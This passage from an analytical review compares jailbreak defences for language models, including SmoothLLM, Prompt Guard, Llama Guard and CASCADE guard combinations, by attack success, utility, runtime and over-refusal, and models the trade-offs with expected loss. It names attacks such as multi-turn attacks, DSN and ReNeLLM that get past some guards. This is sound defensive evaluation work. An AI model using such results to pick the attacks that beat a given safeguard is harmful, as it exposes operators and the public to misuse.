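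Goal prioritisation, a prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, cut Qwen2's GSM8K score from 80% to 2%. Over-refusal seems an unlikely cause, because the same system refused only 1.2% of the Open Assistant requests. The long prompt may have changed the format of the answers so that the marking program couldn't read them. Self-Defend cut Mistral's GSM8K score from 55% to 1%. Refusals probably account for much of that drop, since the system also refused 68% of the Open Assistant requests.

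Zhang and colleagues conclude that defences which make a model examine the intent behind a request interfere with the model's reasoning. They may be right, but they don't report how many exam questions each system refused or answered in an unreadable format, so we can't tell lost ability from refusals and formatting errors in their results.

### Runtime results

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, SmoothLLM has the most consistent runtime result, with latency about six times the undefended level on all six models. On Llama-3.1-8B, latency rose from 12.5 to 75.2 seconds and energy use from about 3,000 to 17,900 joules. These are increases of about 500%, which Zhang and colleagues report as more than 400%.

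Mia and colleagues found more variation, and the slowest defence depended on the model. SmoothLLM raised the response time from 72 to 825 seconds on Qwen3.5-4B (11 times the undefended level), but from 14 to 59 seconds on Llama (about four times). RPO slowed Llama more than Qwen, raising the response time from 14 to 150 seconds on Llama (11 times) and from 72 to 194 seconds on Qwen (under three times).

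The unit matters as well. By tokens, SmoothLLM added only 29% on Qwen, so the count evidently leaves out most of the text from its extra copies of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues seem to have included those copies, because their output tokens rose sixfold along with the latency. With Llama Guard the disagreement runs the other way. They name it alongside SmoothLLM as having the largest overhead, because it raised input tokens on Llama from 67 to 789, but latency stayed at about 12.4 seconds. An operator who pays by the token would notice the guard, and one who runs the models on its own GPUs might not. (It is also possible that the timing left out the guard.)

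Some of the figures from Mia and colleagues look wrong. On Qwen, Prompt Guard refused everything and used 139 tokens but took 71 seconds, while the undefended model used 2,286 tokens and took 72 seconds. Self-Eval and the self-reminder have identical token counts to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. Efficiency makes up a third of the overall score that puts the self-reminder first on Qwen, so these possible errors make that ranking less reliable.

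### Where the studies agree and disagree

None of the four studies found a defence that was best on every measure, and neither did Mai and colleagues with USEBench. Wang and colleagues averaged five scores for each guard, covering attacks, false alarms, delay and memory. When GuardReasoner was used to check prompts, it had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) but the worst average of the 13, behind even the perplexity filter, which stopped almost no attacks.

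The studies also agree that a defence can work well on one model and badly on another. The self-reminder is the clearest case, since it appears in three of the four:

- Xu and colleagues found that it removed 91% of attack success on Llama-3-8B and 31% on Mistral-7B.
- Zhang and colleagues found that it cut acceptance of plain harmful requests from 7.5% to 3.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 28.0% to 27.8% on Mistral.
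- Mia and colleagues found that it cut jailbreak success on Llama from 34.0% to 6.4%, while over-refusal rose from 8% to 22%.

USEBench found a large rise in over-refusal on Llama 3 too. An operator can be fairly confident that a safety reminder makes Llama models refuse both attackers and ordinary users more often, and that it has much less effect on Mistral.

The defences also share a weakness to multi-turn attacks. These attacks beat most of the guards that Wang and colleagues tested and were among the few that got past Hidden State Guard in Security Cube.

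Results conflict most sharply for Prompt Guard. Wang and colleagues ranked it first on their combined score and found few false alarms, but in tests by Mia and colleagues it refused every harmless XSTest prompt. Differences in version, threshold or the rule for what counts as a block could explain the gap. Operators should test Prompt Guard on their own traffic before relying on either result.

Llama Guard's results conflict as well. When it checked prompts for Llama-3-8B, it cut attack success by an average of 58% in Security Cube but only 4% in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different attacks and different judges. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard as a defence and also used it as one of their two judges, which could have favoured it, although people decided the cases where the judges disagreed.

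The four studies do not show how much any of these defences would add to the jailbreak resistance of a current model, because every jailbreak test of a defence used a base model from 2024 or earlier. The one recent model in the defence tests, Qwen3.5-4B, was tested only on plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues also attacked ten models with no added defence, and the average ASR ranged from 62% on Mistral-7B to 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, so a defence has much less to add on some models than on others.

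## How can a defence be chosen when none wins on all three?

An operator can first discard any defence that another dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining defences form the Pareto frontier. To choose among them, the operator has to decide how much usefulness and computation to give up for extra robustness, a choice they can't make from test results alone.

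### Finding the frontier

In the CASCADE study of September 2026, Luo and Han tested twelve set-ups built from four input guards: Prompt Guard 2 (PG), WildGuard (WG), gpt-oss-safeguard (OSS) and a perplexity filter (PPL). A combination blocks a request if any of its guards flags it. Utility is a win rate on AlpacaEval, and parameter count is a rough measure of memory. The last two columns show which set-ups are on the frontier without and with memory taken into account.

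| Input guards | Cut in ASR | Change in utility | Parameters (billions) | Frontier, two measures | Frontier, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG | 54.0% | −0.8% | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| OSS | 70.1% | −6.7% | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| PPL | 19.2% | −8.9% | 7 | No | No |
| WG | 79.9% | −9.6% | 7 | No | Yes |
| PG, OSS | 82.3% | −7.0% | 20.1 | Yes | Yes |
| PPL, PG | 69.6% | −9.1% | 7.1 | No | Yes |
| PPL, OSS | 76.4% | −9.4% | 27 | No | No |
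| PG, WG | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 | No | Yes |
| PPL, PG, OSS | 87.2% | −9.6% | 27.1 | Yes | Yes |
| PG, WG, OSS | 94.2% | −9.9% | 27.1 | Yes | Yes |
| PPL, PG, WG | 90.2% | −12.1% | 14.1 | No | Yes |
| All four | 95.4% | −11.5% | 34.1 | Yes | Yes |

On attack success rate (ASR) and utility alone, the trio of PPL, PG and OSS dominates the pair of PG and WG because it has the same utility and cuts ASR slightly more. But the trio needs about 27 billion parameters and the pair about 7 billion, so the pair returns to the frontier when memory is included. Six of the twelve set-ups are on the frontier with two measures, and ten with three. With each extra measure, a weak option is more likely to be best at something, so comparing set-ups on many measures may rule out very few of them.

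The trio's lead is also tiny. Across five attacks on two models, with 100 goals each, 122 attempts succeeded against the trio and 125 against the pair, so an operator with plenty of memory should treat the two as tied.

Being on the frontier doesn't make a defence good. An undefended model is on the frontier too, since it loses no utility and needs no extra memory. So is a program that refuses everything, because it cuts ASR by 100% and none of the guards does.

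### How CASCADE reached its recommendations

Luo and Han compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, all of them input guards, prompt changes or output guards. They considered only attackers who send a single prompt and see only the model's text. They then narrowed the field in four steps:

1. They ran the attacks on six undefended models and chose five effective ones to represent the rest. Attacks of the same kind had the same query budget, between 5 and 80 queries per goal depending on the kind.
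2. They measured the utility of single defences and of combinations at the same stage, such as several input guards together. From each group of equal size, they kept the four with the best utility.
3. They ran the five attacks on the remaining set-ups, with the same budgets as before, and picked the best at each stage for security, utility or memory.
4. They combined these picks across stages, then measured utility, ASR and delay again.

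This led to three recommendations:

| Priority | Defence | Cut in ASR | Change in utility | Parameters (billions) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | PG and OSS, a self-reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 | 2.16 s |
| Utility | PG and OSS, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 | 0.48 s |
| Efficiency | PG and WG | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 | −0.02 s |

Luo and Han then tried the three defences on two newer models, using 200 goals from HarmBench. They also counted how many of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts each system refused. Without a defence, neither model refused any of these prompts.

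| Model | Recommendation | Cut in ASR | Change in utility | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| | Utility | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| | Efficiency | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| | Utility | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| | Efficiency | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

The recommended defences still protected GPT-5.4-mini well, but their labels no longer matched their strengths. The security recommendation does better than the utility recommendation in all three columns, leaving the utility recommendation with only lower memory use and delay in its favour. The efficiency recommendation loses the most utility on AlpacaEval but refuses only 3 of the XSTest prompts, against 18 to 20 for the others. Which recommendation harms ordinary users least therefore depends on whether their requests are more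 like those in AlpacaEval or XSTest.

The labels may have changed because the original figures came from different models. Luo and Han measured ASR on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, utility on Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, and delay only on Llama 3. Every row of the first two tables combines figures from different models, so the frontier might look different on any single model.

On GPT-5.4-mini, 3 of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded against the utility recommendation and 44 against the efficiency recommendation, compared with 281 against the undefended model. The two recommendations' cuts in ASR are closer, at 92.3% and 90.4%, because each is an average of the percentage reductions for the different attacks. One attack, DSN, had succeeded on only 4 of 200 goals against the undefended model, so a single remaining success took five points off the utility recommendation's average. Another, ReNeLLM,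 still succeeded on 21.5% of goals against the efficiency recommendation, while no attack exceeded 1% against the utility recommendation.

The choice of attacks also matters. The perplexity filter's 19.2% comes entirely from DSN, whose success rate fell from 93% to 1% on Vicuna. The filter achieved nothing against the other four attacks, so a different set of five could have made it look useless or much stronger. Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that suit a particular defence because they chose them on undefended models. They argue that tailoring the attacks could look like cherry-picking, and that running all 19 against every defence would have taken too many resources.

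The defence recommended for efficiency has a delay of −0.02 seconds, possibly because it blocks some ordinary requests. Shorter answers could also explain it, since the self-reminder alone blocks nothing and still reduced the average response time by 0.51 seconds.

### Setting limits on two measures

An operator can choose from the frontier by setting limits on two measures and taking the defence that does best on the third. Luo and Han give ASR, utility and delay for 15 set-ups. If the operator accepts at most a 10% loss of utility and half a second of delay, the best choice is the utility recommendation, which cuts ASR by 94.6%. If the operator accepts a 10.5% loss, they can add a self-reminder to that set-up, which cuts ASR by 96.7% with no measured delay.

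Such a small change in a limit shouldn't determine the choice by accident, so it helps to check which defences just miss each limit. Limits work best when they reflect a real constraint, such as a GPU's memory. They also depend on the use. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guards for robots, points out that checking every action can reduce how often the robot acts. A half-second delay is a minor nuisance in a chat window but could be unacceptable for a moving machine.

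Luo and Han considered a fixed 10% limit for utility but decided against it, because a win rate measures quality relative to another model and has no obvious acceptable level. Keeping the four best in each group avoids that problem, but it let through RPO, the optimised safety prompt, which ranked fourth among single prompt changes even though it lost 16.3% of utility and cut ASR by only 2.2%.

### Weighting the measures

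A weighted index combines the measures into one score, and its weights can decide the ranking. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of national security and public safety risks, scores models from 0 to 100 on risk and over-refusal, with lower scores better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.69 and 5.2. An index would rank Claude first only if it gave risk enough weight to outweigh o1's lower over-refusal. This example compares whole models, but the same calculation applies to defences.

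| Weight on risk : over-refusal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 17.9 | 13.4 | o1 |
| 3 : 1 | 16.0 | 17.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The ranking changes when risk counts about 2.2 times as much as over-refusal. Scale AI's FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by risk alone and shows over-refusal in brackets, so readers can see the trade-off.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered into a single weighted mean, with more weight on refusals. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched it on 1 December 2026 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index uses versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and the company's own test of common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis justifies the extra weight on refusals by the fact that the index covers only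 harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. An operator worried about milder misuse would have less reason to accept the same weights.

The index doesn't include cost. The company's *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* charts cost per task separately and offers a tool that recommends models based on the user's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost. The index tests closed models through their developers' own services but open models without any safety classifiers, so a gap between a closed and an open model may come from a guard that the open model's operator could add.

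The kind of mean also affects the score. If an ordinary mean gives refusals three quarters of the weight, a model that refuses everything scores 75 out of 100. Mai and colleagues use an equally weighted geometric mean for USEIndex, which gives such a model zero.

Even a plain average gives each test a weight. The Center for AI Safety averages six tests for its Risk Index, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. If three of the six measured nearly the same thing, it would make up half the score. This seems to be a real problem, because *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, analysed eight benchmarks across 192 models and reports that safety benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily.

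### Expected loss

Instead of weighting percentages, an operator can estimate the damage each defence would allow or cause. Let π be the share of requests that are attacks, H the harm from one successful attack, F the harm from one wrongful refusal, and c the runtime cost per request, all in the same unit. The expected loss per request is

$$L = \pi\cdot\text{ASR}\cdot H + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{over-refusal rate}\cdot F + c .$$

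Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of which are attacks. Defence A has an ASR of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 1%, while defence B has an ASR of 1% and an over-refusal rate of 3%. A lets through five attacks and refuses 9,999 harmless requests, while B lets through one attack and refuses 29,997. B therefore stops four more attacks but wrongly refuses about 20,000 more requests, or about 5,000 for each extra attack stopped. If both take the same amount of computation, B is better only when a successful attack does more harm than about 5,000 wrongful refusals.

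That figure depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Attacks per million requests | Extra attacks B stops | Extra refusals | Extra refusals per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | About 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 4 | About 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | About 20,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 19,800 | About 50 |

The severity of each error matters just as much. If a wrongful refusal wastes ten cents of a user's time and there are 100 attacks per million, B is worthwhile when a successful attack does more than $500 of damage. But some wrongful refusals do far more harm, such as when a nurse urgently needs information about an overdose.

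Runtime cost can be added to the same calculation. If B's computation costs an extra tenth of a cent per request, that adds $1,000 to the $2,000 of wasted time, and each extra attack stopped then costs $750.

The formula also shows what a weighted index assumes. If we ignore runtime, giving ASR and over-refusal equal weight ranks defences correctly only when πH = (1 − π)F. This requires a successful attack to be 9,999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for a service with 100 attacks per million requests, but 99 times as bad for one with 10,000, so a fixed set of weights can't suit both services.

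Counting successful attacks can still overstate the benefit of B. If all 100 attacks come from one person who wants one dangerous answer, the first success causes most of the harm. If the attempts are independent, that person has a 99.4% chance of at least one success against A and 63.4% against B. B then prevents 0.36 harmful outcomes on average instead of 4, with about 55,000 refusals for each one prevented. A successful attack may also cause no harm, so *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* counts unsafe instructions that get past a guard separately from cases in which the robot causes the hazard. For a chatbot, H should be an average that includes the answers nobody acts on.

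### When the inputs are uncertain

The share of a defence's interventions that are correct depends on how many requests are attacks, which few operators know. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with a related problem, gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of harmless interactions. When attacks fall from 1% of traffic to 0.1%, the share of its interventions that are correct falls from 47.6% to 8.3%.

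The operator can instead try a range of values and see whether the choice changes. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) does this for a system that decides how to respond to odd sensor readings. It recalculates expected cost under 144 combinations of attack frequency, error costs and the effectiveness of human review. The method with the lowest expected cost was always one of those the paper proposes, but it varied between combinations. The version that waits six hours before deciding had the lowest expected cost in 113 of them, partly because the calculation assigns no cost to waiting. Even a small hourly cost would have favoured deciding at once. An analysis of jailbreak defences that leaves out runtime could favour slow defences in the same way.

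Suppose the operator choosing between A and B thinks a successful attack is between 10,000 and 100,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. B is then better at either 100 or 1,000 attacks per million for any ratio in that range. At 10 attacks per million, the better defence depends on the ratio, so it would help to narrow down that estimate before choosing.

A service may also be able to use both defences. Suppose 2% of requests concern chemistry and contain 80 of the 100 attacks. If B handles only those requests and A handles the rest, the service stops 3.2 more attacks than with A alone, with about 400 extra refusals. That is roughly 125 extra refusals per additional attack stopped, compared with 5,000 if B handles everything. B would probably refuse chemistry requests more often than ordinary ones, but even if the gap in over-refusal were nine times as wide there, the figure would be about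 1,100, still much lower than 5,000.

### Who should set the values

The operator pays for computation and loses customers when its model refuses too often, but much of the harm from a successful attack may fall on people who never used the service. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore set H too low. It is well placed to judge how much delays matter and, with evidence from users, how much refusals matter, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide how much risk to impose on outsiders.

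For severe harms, a public body could set a minimum level of robustness and let operators choose among the defences that meet it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should establish safety and robustness standards, drawing on industry practice but keeping authority over the requirements. FAR.AI has proposed a voluntary version, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as a shared minimum built from defences that developers already run. Their existing use shows that such a standard is practical to meet, but it doesn't show that the standard requires enough robustness.

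A developer can also meet a minimum standard for robustness alone by refusing more harmless requests. Any such standard should therefore require developers to publish over-refusal rates for the same system, including for the chemists, doctors and security researchers whose requests most resemble attacks.
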